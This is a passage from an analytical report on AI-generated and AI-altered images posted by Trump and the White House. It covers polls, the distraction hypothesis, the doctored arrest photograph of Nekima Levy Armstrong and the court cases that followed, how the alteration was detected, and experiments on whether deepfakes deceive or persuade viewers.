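Official accounts also attract more attention than they used to. Pew Research Center's *Federal agency X accounts are getting far more engagement* (2026) compared the first year of Trump's second term with Biden's last year. The median number of likes and reposts per post rose from 2,112 to 8,614 on the White House account and from 57 to 2,268 on the main DHS account. Both accounts also posted more than twice as often. These figures cover every kind of post, so they don't isolate the effect of the AI-generated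 images. Changes in X's users or in how it ranks posts may also have contributed to the rise.

It is unclear how many followers the White House account has. Pew Research Center put the number at 8.5 million in February 2026, nearly three times Tuquero's figure for the previous October. Four months of growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### What Americans think of the images

Pollsters have mostly asked about particular images. YouGov showed the three videos to 1,091 adult citizens in an online poll from 20 to 22 October 2025 and asked whether they approved of Trump posting each one. In its earlier poll of 1,135 adult citizens, YouGov asked whether it was acceptable for politicians to make fun of their opponents.

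The result Axios reported for the picture of Trump as a Christ-like healer came from a survey by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the pollsters asked only 1,268 of the 2,560 respondents about the picture, so the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points.

| Poll | Dates | Subject of the question | All respondents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
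| YouGov | 4–8 September 2025 | Politicians making fun of opponents | 50% unacceptable, 35% acceptable | 41% acceptable |
| YouGov | 20–22 October 2025 | Trump posting the fighter-jet video | 70% disapprove, 19% approve | 43% disapprove, 42% approve |
| YouGov | 20–22 October 2025 | Trump posting the Obama arrest video | 69% disapprove, 21% approve | 38% disapprove, 48% approve |
| YouGov | 20–22 October 2025 | Trump posting "Trump Gaza" | 66% disapprove, 20% approve | 35% disapprove, 45% approve |
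| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 24–28 April 2026 | Trump posting the healer picture | 87% negative | 79% negative |

Most people in the October poll had not seen the videos before YouGov showed them, so their answers describe how Americans react when they have to watch the videos, not how the videos affect the people who come across them. Some of the disapproval may also have little to do with the videos themselves. The same respondents disapproved of online videos made with AI tools by 62% to 23%, and 53% thought Trump's social media posts were usually or always inappropriate.

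Republicans' reactions matter more to a campaign that wants to rally its supporters, and they were mixed. Forty-three percent of Republicans described the fighter-jet video as "funny", the word they chose most often, but about as many disapproved of Trump's posting it. The healer picture was much less popular with them.

The Angus Reid Institute's *Roiling the religious right*, based on an online survey from 15 to 20 April 2026, found that 68% of Americans thought the healer picture went too far. Only half of Trump's "MAGA-aligned" supporters believed that he had meant it as a joke, although a Trump adviser said that "everyone thought it was a joke".

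A campaign can gain from material that most people dislike if it makes supporters more likely to vote or donate, but none of these polls measured that effect. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, told Boak that Trump's posts can energise his base, but the voters likely to decide the midterms "are not going to be won over with memes" because they care most about prices. His judgement may well be right.

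Boak also pointed out that the memes had not raised Trump's approval rating. This is weak evidence that they don't work, because the war with Iran and the price of petrol affect the rating too, and nobody knows what it would have been without the memes. Walter Scheirer said in AFP's *‘Strategic distraction?’ Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* that the November midterms would determine whether the "AI fantasies" resonated with voters, but people vote for many reasons, so a national result can't show what effect the memes had either.

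### Are the images a distraction?

Some critics think Trump uses the images to draw attention away from bad news. Tuquero wrote in October 2025 that they "distract the public from other topics", as many of Trump's other provocative posts do. Nora Benavidez of Free Press told AFP in June 2026, five months before the midterms, that the images were "yet another strategic distraction". She argued that people busy debating Trump's likeness to Christ might not have the time or energy to challenge him over the war or the cost of living.

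Todd Belt of George Washington University argued differently in the same article, saying that Trump had failed to solve many problems and was "flooding the information environment with positive images of himself". His argument fits many of the 2026 images better. Pictures of sunken Iranian ships remind people of the war, and a Labor Day weekend video in which Trump uses the superhero Green Lantern's ring to put up factories reminds them of the economy. Like advertisements, these images present Trump's problems as successes rather than drawing attention away from them.

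Trump's other posts also covered those subjects. NPR counted 247 posts about Iran and 177 about the economy in the first four months of 2026. Only the 2026 elections came up more often.

The weekend of 19 and 20 July 2025 is a better example of possible distraction. Political Wire (2025) quoted a New York Times report that Trump, under pressure over the Epstein files, had spent the weekend posting about "anything else". Besides the fake video of Obama's arrest, he posted a fake photograph of Obama and members of his administration in prison clothes and a compilation of 25 stunts. He also threatened to block a stadium deal unless Washington's football team took back its old name.

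But an account that posts about 18 times a day will publish something unrelated during almost any scandal, and most presidents face some bad news in most weeks. To show that the timing is more than a coincidence, a researcher would have to find that AI posts become more frequent after damaging coverage. To show that the distraction works, the researcher would also have to find that the coverage then falls faster than it otherwise would have.

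Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, looked for both effects in Trump's first term. They compared two years of his tweets with New York Times and ABC evening news coverage of Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump's tweets mentioned China, jobs or immigration about one extra time for every five extra ABC headlines about the investigation. Each extra mention was associated with roughly 0.5 fewer mentions of Russia or Mueller in the next day's New York Times.

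The second result was statistically weaker than the first, and neither proves causation. Still, the researchers found no such pattern for coverage of Brexit, which posed no political risk to Trump.

Peterson looked for the first effect in Trump's Truth Social posts from October 2024 to October 2025. He used a language model to convert the text of each post into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured novelty as how much each day's posts differed from those of the previous week. Novelty rose after Fox News mentioned Epstein more often. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in Fox's coverage was associated with a total increase of 0.28 standard deviations in novelty over four days. Peterson found no comparable association for CNN or MSNBC.

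This is evidence that how provocative Trump is depends on what is in the news. Later coverage of Epstein did not predict how unusual his posts were, so the posts probably did not cause the coverage. But the novelty measure cannot distinguish a new subject from a new style, and Peterson did not test whether coverage of Epstein declined after the unusual posts.

The study also provides little evidence about AI-generated images, because it analysed only text. The video of Obama's arrest could have counted only through its accompanying text. Nobody appears to have tested the AI posts separately. The 36 that Tuquero found over nine months would be a small sample for such an analysis, though the bursts of posts in 2026 would provide more.

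### Other politicians

Gavin Newsom has openly imitated Trump's style. On 4 November 2025, after Democrats won several important elections, he posted an apparently AI-generated video in which wrestlers with Democratic leaders' faces knock down Trump and other Republicans. Chopra reported that in December Newsom posted the video of Trump and two officials in handcuffs with the words "It's cuffing season", slang for the colder months, when single people look for a partner. Newsom may run for president in 2028, so campaigning is an obvious explanation for his videos too.

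In YouGov's September 2025 poll, half of Americans called Trump's posts usually or always inappropriate, while 24% said the same of Newsom's. But 45% were unsure about Newsom's, and the poll took place before he posted either of those videos.

Daepp and colleagues found that deception was not the main aim of political AI use in India and Taiwan either. They interviewed 35 people in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India in June 2024, mostly after its election. The interviewees in Taiwan worked against online manipulation, for example as fact-checkers or journalists. Those in India also included consultants and influencers who made political material.

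Many of them had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and they often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. In Taiwan, interviewees saw deception as one part of a larger effort to make certain political stories seem more widespread than they were.

Interviews are limited evidence here because people who make propaganda have a reason to play down deception, and fact-checkers miss the hidden fakes that succeed. The Indian creators' caution may also not apply to Trump, since a president has less to fear from a lawsuit or an offended client. If his images are usually obvious fakes, it is more likely because such images are entertaining and easy to share.

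Ordinary American candidates are also using more AI. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber studied 12,977 candidates in federal, state and local races from 2023 to 2025. They ran detection software on the text of campaign websites, emails and posts on X, and used an OpenAI model to identify AI-generated images. The amount of AI content they detected rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House of Representatives. Overall, the tools flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images.

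The figure for images is uncertain. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the model on 340 images that earlier researchers had labelled, half of them as AI-generated, and it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the other half. Errors at that rate could account for every AI-generated image the model found in the campaign material. The increase over time is more reliable than the figure itself, provided the model's error rate stayed about the same.

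The researchers found that candidates disclosed their use of AI only once across all the campaign websites, and never in a sample of 505 X posts with images that the model had flagged as AI-generated. Some of those images were probably genuine.

Incumbents' campaigns used about 20% less AI than challengers' campaigns, though the difference was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trump does not fit that pattern, because he holds office and uses AI often. Tucker would explain this by saying that Trump still behaves like a candidate. However, the study did not cover video, the format of Trump's best-known AI posts.

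## Altered photographs, from the Levy Armstrong arrest onwards

On 22 January 2026, two days after the first year ended, the White House account posted a genuine photograph of Levy Armstrong under arrest that someone had altered to make her appear to cry. The picture is especially hard to defend as satire or campaigning, because those don't require viewers to believe the scenes they show.

### The arrest and the post

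Federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest at Cities Church in St Paul, where a local ICE official serves as a pastor. The government had sent more than 3,000 agents to the area for an immigration operation, and on 7 January an ICE agent had shot and killed a local woman, Renee Good. On Sunday 18 January, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al*, about 40 "agitators" entered the church in a "coordinated takeover-style attack", and members of the congregation fled in fear. Prosecutors charged Levy Armstrong and two others under the FACE Act, a 1994 law that is best known for protecting access to abortion clinics but also covers places of worship.

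Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, published the original photograph in two posts on X. It shows Levy Armstrong looking calm as officers escort her. About half an hour later, the White House account posted an altered version, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*. In that version, Levy Armstrong is sobbing and her skin appears darker. The text called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". The picture had no label disclosing the changes, and the post drew more than 6 million views.

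On the same day, prosecutors also tried to keep her in custody by appealing a magistrate's order releasing the three defendants on conditions. A court rejected the appeal the next day. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers lists both documents on its page *United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*.

X users soon attached a Community Note, a correction that appears under a post once enough users who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. According to *White House alters arrest photo of ICE protester*, the note described the photograph as "digitally altered to make Nekima Levy Armstrong appear to be in distress" and added that Noem had posted the unedited version. A DHS press release about the arrest also used the unaltered picture.

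When The Intercept asked about the picture, a White House spokesperson pointed to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the communications official. Dorr attacked people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes" and repeated that the memes would continue. He did not deny that the picture had been altered or explain why. He also wrote as if Levy Armstrong had already been convicted, although prosecutors had only just charged her.

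Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, was at the arrest and told The Intercept that she was "calm, rational, and dignified". She later released her own video of the arrest.

### How people established that the picture was altered

The best evidence that the White House's picture was altered is the original, which Noem posted. The two pictures show the same instant from the same position, so they cannot both be accurate. The Intercept's image searches support Noem's version, because hers appeared first and the weeping version appeared nowhere before the White House posted it. Kushner's description also matches Noem's picture, and the White House never claimed that its own version was the true one.

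Further evidence came from Resemble.AI, a company that sells deepfake detectors, whose software flagged the White House version. Developers train such a detector on many real and AI-generated pictures until it learns small differences in texture, noise or lighting that tend to separate them. It then scores new pictures. It can examine images from any AI tool, even one that adds no watermark, but its score is a statistical guess.

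The reliability of that guess depends on how common fakes are among the pictures tested. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine photographs. If 50 of 1,000 pictures are fake, it will flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine photographs, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. Those error rates are invented, but the model that Gueorguieva and colleagues used on campaign material raised false alarms about as often. Noem's original had already given people a strong reason to suspect that the arrest photograph had been altered, so a warning from the detector was much more likely to be right in that case.

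Google's AI tools mark the images they make or edit with SynthID, a pattern of very slight changes to many pixels that people cannot see but Google's checking software can detect. An ordinary photograph should almost never contain the pattern by chance, so a positive result is strong evidence that a Google tool was involved, whether or not the picture looks fake.

A watermark check can confirm that someone used a particular company's software on a picture, but a negative result does not show that the picture is genuine. The editor may have used another company's tool, or later compression, cropping or editing may have damaged the watermark.

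The Intercept's first SynthID check indicated that someone had altered the White House picture with Google's AI. Google then asked for more tests, which gave inconsistent results, including one that classified the picture as authentic. "We're trying to understand the discrepancy," a Google spokesperson said, but the company did not answer repeated questions about it. On 24 January The Intercept changed its article and headline to reflect the later results.

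If "authentic" meant that nobody had altered the picture, that result was wrong, as a comparison with Noem's version shows. It may have been right in the narrower sense that the editor hadn't used Google's software. Or the first result may have been right, and the checking software later missed the pattern. Without an explanation from Google, outsiders have no good way to tell which happened.

The photograph was therefore altered, but no one has proved which tool was used. The result from Resemble.AI makes AI the most likely method, though a skilled person could have painted the tears by hand in ordinary editing software. No one has publicly identified the editor. The uncertainty about the tool matters for judging how well SynthID works, but much less for judging the White House, which published a false picture of a real arrest whatever software the editor used.

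The darker skin in the White House picture is harder to interpret, because the picture alone doesn't establish whether the editor intended it. AI tools often redraw a whole face when a user asks for one change, and the new face can differ in colour as well as expression. Levy Armstrong is Black, and her lawyers treated the darkening as part of the insult. Time magazine drew similar complaints in 1994 when it darkened the police photograph of O. J. Simpson, another Black defendant awaiting trial, for its cover.

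### Why calling it a meme doesn't help

The account's earlier posts support David Rand's suspicion that the White House called this picture a meme to shield itself from criticism. Several of them showed people in tears, always with some sign of mockery.

The March 2025 picture of an arrested woman was a cartoon, and the image of Elizabeth Warren showed her weeping in costume as Eva Perón. In July 2025 the account posted an altered photograph of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California who had criticised an immigration raid on farmworkers. Common Dreams reported that someone had added tears to his official portrait, and the post called him "Cryin' Jimmy". The nickname made it clear that the White House was teasing him, and few people would expect a congressman to cry in an official portrait.

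The altered arrest picture was believable because people do cry when officers arrest them, and Common Dreams noted that the change was hard to notice without the original. Unlike the picture of Trump as a Jedi, it could give viewers who missed the alteration a false belief about how a real person behaved at a real event.

The White House did not link to the original photograph, which Noem, a cabinet member, had just posted, and its audience learned from other users that the original existed. A defender could argue that the White House hid nothing because the original was already public, and people who had seen Noem's post might have understood the altered version as a taunt. That is probably the best case for calling it a joke, but it applies only to people who saw both pictures.

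The obvious purpose of adding the tears was to humiliate Levy Armstrong by making a composed opponent look broken. This could work only if viewers believed the tears were real or enjoyed seeing the government invent them. The tears are therefore hard to dismiss as trivial, even though they have no bearing on whether she broke the law at the church.

### Rules on statements before trial

American law limits what officials may publish about a defendant before trial, because future jurors may see it. The main limits apply to prosecutors. A Justice Department regulation, 28 C.F.R. 50.2, bars the department's staff from releasing information to influence a trial. It also restricts their statements about a defendant's character or guilt, and they are not supposed to release photographs of a defendant unless doing so serves a law enforcement purpose.

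The American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid lawyers in a case from making public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice it. Prosecutors must also take reasonable care to stop investigators and others who work with them from making such statements. Anna Bower, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, suggested that the White House picture could count as a "prejudicial extrajudicial statement", the legal term for this kind of publicity.

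Neither set of rules is easy to apply to the White House account. The regulation covers the Justice Department, and the aides who run the account are not prosecutors and, in most cases, are probably not acting as lawyers. A defendant would have to show that the aides were working closely enough with the prosecutors for the prosecutors to be responsible for them. A White House aide may therefore be able to post something about a defendant that the attorney general is not allowed to post.

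If the rules did apply, the caption might be a bigger problem than the tears. The tears could make some jurors feel sorry for her, but the caption, "Orchestrating church riots", states as fact much of what the prosecutors have to prove. It would be equally prejudicial beside Noem's unaltered photograph.

Two defence lawyers gave The Intercept different predictions about how much the picture would matter. Jeffrey Lichtman thought it could conceivably prejudice the case because it makes Levy Armstrong look "weak and scared", which some people might take as a sign of guilt. He would also use it as evidence of a political prosecution, because he thought the White House controlled Pam Bondi, the attorney general responsible for the arrest. Ron Kuby, a veteran civil rights lawyer, said he would try to stop it from happening again but did not expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful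 sanction. He thought the real outrage was that the government had turned "a simple disorderly conduct case" into a federal prosecution.

Lichtman described two uses for the picture, as a source of prejudice and as evidence of motive, while Kuby predicted what a judge would do about it. Kuby is probably right about prejudice. Judges usually deal with unfair publicity by asking potential jurors what they have seen and, if necessary, by delaying or moving the trial. Jurors who remember a weeping woman from a post many months earlier can be told that the picture was false. Motive is a separate question, because the picture could be evidence of it even if no juror had seen the post.

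### A ruling in another Minnesota case

A federal judge in Minnesota has since counted officials' posts against the government in a different case. Officers accused Nasra Ahmed of hitting one of them with an egg and spitting in another's face on 14 January 2026. On 28 January, Bondi announced on X that agents had arrested 16 "Minnesota rioters", then named them and posted booking photographs of several, including Ahmed. She posted the announcement at 12:53 p.m., about an hour before the court unsealed the charges, and it had more than 3.3 million views. DHS later posted Ahmed's photograph too, with the caption "ARRESTED: ASSAULT, SPITTING ON OFFICER".

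In May the government asked to drop the case while keeping the option to bring the charges again. Judge John Tunheim instead dismissed it permanently, for three reasons given in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Dismissing Case With Prejudice* (2026). The government had not explained why it wanted to drop the charges, it seemed to be avoiding an order to hand over evidence, and its conduct at the start, including Bondi's posts, supported an inference that it was harassing Ahmed. Tunheim found that the posts had broken the court's sealing order, had probably violated a Justice Department regulation and had "undermined the presumption of innocence".

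The ruling gives some help to Levy Armstrong, whom Kushner also represents. It establishes that a judge may treat social media posts as evidence of how the government is behaving, and the photographs in Ahmed's case had not even been altered. But Ahmed's position was much stronger, because the attorney general herself had posted about her in breach of a court order and the government had already given up on the case. Tunheim only had to decide whether prosecutors could try again, whereas Levy Armstrong wants a judge to stop a prosecution the government is still pursuing.

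### The picture in the church case

Levy Armstrong's lawyers used the picture within weeks, in a dispute over the conditions of her release. She needed permission to travel and could not have a gun in her home, while co-defendants released on 30 January had lighter conditions. Her lawyers asked for equal treatment, not for an end to the case. Their motion, quoted in Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*, said the altered photo made it "falsely appear that she was crying" and darkened her face. They cited it as evidence of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith".

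A grand jury indicted Levy Armstrong and eight others on 29 January, and a new indictment on 26 February named 39 people. The government dropped the charges against one of them in March. The remaining 38 include two journalists, Georgia Fort and the former CNN presenter Don Lemon, who say they were reporting on the protest. Lemon and Levy Armstrong were among five defendants who pleaded not guilty on 13 February, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Don Lemon, Nekima Levy Armstrong plead not guilty in church protest* (2026).

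Fort's lawyers briefly mention the alteration in a request to dismiss the charges against her as vindictive, meaning that prosecutors brought them to punish her for exercising a right. In a footnote to the 55-page *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*, Walker, Ebert, Salomão Nascimento and colleagues (2026) argue that the government staged and filmed arrests and spread the footage after altering Levy Armstrong's. They object to unequal treatment, because the government made its own favourable coverage of the case while prosecuting a journalist for hers.

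Lemon's lawyers rely on a different White House post and do not mention the Levy Armstrong picture. On 30 January, after agents had arrested Lemon at a Los Angeles hotel, the White House account posted his photograph with the words "When life gives you lemons". In *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*, Thompson, Lowell, Kolansky and colleagues (2026) treat the post as a sign that punishment was the aim. They cite a 1987 appeals court decision under which courts should consider the conduct of the government as a whole, not just one prosecutor's feelings. If a judge accepts that approach, it will matter less that the rules on pretrial statements don't clearly cover White House aides.

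Even so, a mocking post is weak evidence of why prosecutors brought a case, because an official can despise someone who has been charged for good reasons. The Levy Armstrong picture could help to show the government's attitude before the indictments, but it cannot explain the original decision to charge her, because the government filed its first complaint on 20 January, two days before the White House posted the picture. Lemon's lawyers acknowledge that few defendants in the federal appeals circuit that includes Minnesota have overturned a first indictment on this ground. His motion and Fort's rely much more on other evidence, such as an agent's false sworn statements that the two journalists had chanted with the protesters.

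By the end of August the defendants had filed dozens of motions, including requests to dismiss the charges against all 38 (MPR News, *Cities Church defendants file dozens of motions challenging charges*, 2026). In joint motions, defendants alleged vindictive and selective prosecution and "outrageous government misconduct". The government opposed both in October, and NACDL's list, which runs to 16 October, contains no ruling on either.

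The first of four hearings on the motions took place in early November (MPR News, *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges*, 2026). Defence lawyers argued that the charges were politically motivated, and prosecutors disagreed (Combs, *Cities Church Protest*, 2026). The court has not yet settled the disagreement between Lichtman and Kuby. If the judge dismisses the case, the picture is unlikely to be the main reason.

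### Xi Jinping and the White House column

The arrest photograph may have begun a trend. In September 2026, Trump's own account posted a picture of him with Xi Jinping, the president of China, and in October it posted the apparently AI-edited photograph of a restored White House column.

Both subjects are plausible. Trump and Xi do meet, so a made-up or altered picture of them together could pass for a record of diplomacy, whereas a picture of Trump in papal robes could not convince people that he had been elected pope. The column picture comes closer to a false record because Trump used it to show off finished work. Builders and architects often publish artificial pictures of planned buildings, and nobody objects if they say so, but an edited photograph offered as proof of a result is useful only if it is accurate.

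Both pictures are much less serious than the one of Levy Armstrong. A flattering picture of a column may mislead people about a renovation, but it doesn't humiliate anyone, and anyone near the White House can compare it with the building. Levy Armstrong was a private citizen facing federal prosecution. Without Noem's original, her defenders would have had to rely on witnesses and her own video to show that the government's picture was false.

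The three pictures show that both accounts have used realistic images that misrepresent, or at least could misrepresent, real people or things, but they don't establish that realistic alterations are replacing fantasy. Realistic material was already part of the first year, including the altered portrait of Gomez in July 2025 and the fake medbed report that September. Fantasy pictures also multiplied in 2026, and the Labor Day burst came in the same month as the Xi picture.

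The newsroom counts cannot settle the matter either, because newsrooms were likely to miss or leave out subtle changes to genuine photographs. People caught the change to Levy Armstrong's face quickly because another official had posted the original half an hour earlier. An altered photograph with no public original could stay in the feed unnoticed.

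## Whether the images deceive, persuade or weaken trust in real pictures

The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong could easily mislead people, but nobody has measured how many it misled. The same measurement is missing for nearly every AI-generated image that Trump and the White House have posted. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* noted an "abundance of literature speculating" about the harm deepfakes might do. Researchers have also run many experiments on fake images and videos, some with material similar enough to the official posts to be useful.

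### Are viewers deceived?

The New York Times quoted two Truth Social users who replied to the video of Barack Obama's arrest. One wrote, "Whoa.... Did this really happen?" and the other asked if it was "real footage". If they were sincere, their questions express doubt about whether the video was real rather than belief that it was. Two comments can't show what share of viewers were unsure, because most people who watch a video write nothing, and those who feel certain about it have little reason to ask.

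Counting more comments doesn't show how many people were deceived. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) classified about 100 of the most-liked comments on each of two posts about Sudan's politics and civil war. One post contained an AI-generated recording that seemed to show the head of the army discussing an attack on civilians. About 82% of the comments expressed distrust and 9% expressed trust. But some of the distrustful commenters thought the recording was genuine and objected only to the caption, so the 9% doesn't measure how many commenters were deceived. Mohamed warns against inferring beliefs from comments. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that people choose whether to comment online, so commenters' reactions can't be taken to represent the public's.

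In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures into real photographs and AI-generated images. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and improved little with practice. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than chance at identifying AI-generated images, audio or text.

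These results show that people often can't recognise a fake by its appearance, but not that half the audience believes a typical Trump post. Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, and the participants, unlike viewers of the Obama video, had no news coverage to help them.

Knowing the person shown also seems to help people spot a fake. In 2021 the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, some of whom watched a deepfake of a politician. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than genuine speeches, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). The words were probably too out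 of character to be convincing. But the videos also had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so people might be worse at spotting deepfakes made with the tools of 2026.

Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda at Georgetown University, distinguishes images where "no one is fooled" from those meant to manipulate. In an interview for Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?*, she puts the fighter-jet video in the first group. "No one" may be an exaggeration, since more than a third of Americans saw the video, but probably few believed it was real.

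A video from early 2026 is more likely to have deceived people. Some weeks after the Levy Armstrong post, the White House published a TikTok video in which an AI-generated version of Brady Tkachuk, a player on the US ice hockey team, insults Canadians with an obscenity. Tkachuk told reporters that he would never say those words and that he did not control the account. A rude remark about a rival team is much easier to believe than the arrest of a former president, and it would not lead the news if it were true. His denial suggests that the video caused some confusion, but it does not show how much.

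What looks absurd also depends on what a person already believes. After Trump falsely suggested that the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar had staged an attack on herself, fake photographs spread of her smiling beside the attacker, sometimes with a wad of cash. Mother Jones looked at the comments under one that a former Republican congressional candidate had posted on Facebook. Most commenters thought it was real, some recognised it as AI-generated and others could not tell. The commenters were probably unusually receptive, and the article did not trace the pictures to an official account. Still, if people can believe that Omar would pose with her attacker, some of those who already thought Obama was a criminal may have believed he had been arrested.

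The evidence on whether the official images themselves deceive people is therefore weak. YouGov asked Americans whether they had seen three of the videos and approved of them, but not whether they had thought the scenes were real. Researchers could test this better by showing a representative sample of people the posts as they originally appeared, mixed with genuine ones, and asking what had happened in each. They would probably find that many people thought Levy Armstrong had really been crying, but that hardly anyone thought the image of Trump as a Jedi was real.

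### Do fakes still change minds when people know they are fake?

A person can know that a video is fake and still think worse of someone because of it. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Communications Psychology, January 2026).

In the first two, American participants watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official who seemed to admit in a bar to taking a bribe. The researchers made a deepfake of the video by replacing the actor's face with another man's. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched real footage of the actor in which noise from a slot machine hid the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely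 yes"), with 0 for "impossible to say", and explained the rating.

If people disregarded a video they knew was fake, the warned group should have answered much like the control group. In the first experiment, the warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group averaged −0.40. The difference is 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect for a psychology experiment. In the second, the averages were 0.62 and −0.29, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. A third group in the second experiment watched the deepfake without any warning and averaged 2.14. On those figures, the warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect.

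The third experiment used British participants and an entirely AI-generated video in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. People who saw the deepfake with a warning gave an average rating of 1.04, while those who saw a real version without a warning gave 2.00. The table shows the share of people in each experiment who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

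| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake without a warning | Deepfake with a specific warning | Control video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 175 | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2: bribe | 275 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat | 223 | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

Across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people (53%) who saw a deepfake with a specific warning relied on it in this way. The claim in the paper's summary that "most participants" did so is therefore barely true overall, and not true of the second experiment.

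Some of these people may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who agreed that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. But the 52 seem to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake, and someone who is unsure can reasonably give it some weight.

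The more serious problem is that participants had to judge Carter, an invented man, by a fake video inside an invented story, which the researchers call "nested fiction". Participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot and held it against him even if they knew the video was fake. The researchers found no sign of this in the written explanations, but they could not rule it out. The groups were also small. Only 34 people in the second experiment saw the deepfake with the specific warning, and the true effect there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.05 standard deviations.

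A larger follow-up makes it unlikely that the result was a fluke. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning reduced the video's influence on judgements of the politician's guilt but did not eliminate it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness sought publicity and had convictions for fraud. That information and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

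One possible explanation is that the story had no other suspect. People seem to dislike gaps in their understanding of an event and may keep a discredited explanation if they have nothing to replace it with. Participants who became slightly more suspicious of the politician were also not necessarily making a mistake, because they had been warned only that the content was "likely to be false".

The experiment by Hameleers and his colleagues is closer to Trump's posts because it used real politicians. Opinions of Pelosi and of Sybrand Buma, the Dutch politician in the other deepfake, fell even though viewers largely doubted the videos. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, similarly found that a deepfake with low credibility still gave viewers a false belief and harmed their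 view of the politician in it.

But Petrova reports that the damage was limited. It had largely faded by the end of the week, and the Pelosi video did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot. Watching it twice lowered their opinion of her further but did not make her words more believable, so this was not the illusory truth effect. The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician, because other people's opinions were already so low.

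That last result suggests that Trump's attacks have little effect on his own followers, most of whom presumably disliked Obama and Chuck Schumer already. Democrats' opinions of the two men have further to fall, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they had seen the arrest video. But the fake Pelosi seemed to betray her own supporters, and the arrest video does not show Obama doing that. The fake Schumer, who says that nobody likes Democrats, is more like the fake Pelosi. Democrats who knew that Trump had posted the Schumer video might also have become angrier with Trump instead of thinking less of Schumer, which the experiments were not designed to detect.

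None of these experiments tested flattering images, which make up most of the AI posts on Trump's account. A viewer who knows Trump was never a fighter pilot might still come to see him as slightly braver or slightly more ridiculous.

An AFP report on Trump's posts cites a study in *Nature* on AI and persuasion. That study tested conversations with AI, in which a program can answer a person's objections, so it doesn't show how persuasive a picture can be.

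There is fairly good evidence that a fake can influence some people who have heard that it is fake, at least for a few days. There is almost no evidence on whether Trump's images have done so. An experiment could randomly assign people to watch the Obama video, read the same accusation in a plain written post, or see neither, and then ask what they thought of Obama that day and a month later. The written post would let researchers separate the effect of the AI-generated video from the effect of the accusation.

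### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. That person doesn't need to convince everyone, because making people unsure may be enough.

Trump dismissed a real photograph of Kamala Harris's crowd as AI in August 2024, and he did the same as president with a video posted on 1 September 2025. The video appeared to show a person throwing a rubbish bag out of a White House window. A White House official told Time magazine that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. When a reporter asked Trump about it on 2 September, he dismissed it as AI, according to Tuquero. He complained that AI "works both ways", since people can use it to create fakes but can also blame it for real events. Then he said, "If something happens, it's really bad, maybe I'll have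 to just blame AI."

He may have been joking, and the bag was a minor matter. His claim contradicted his staff, who had already treated the video as genuine, so it probably gained him nothing. Still, he described the tactic in public, which politicians who use it rarely do.

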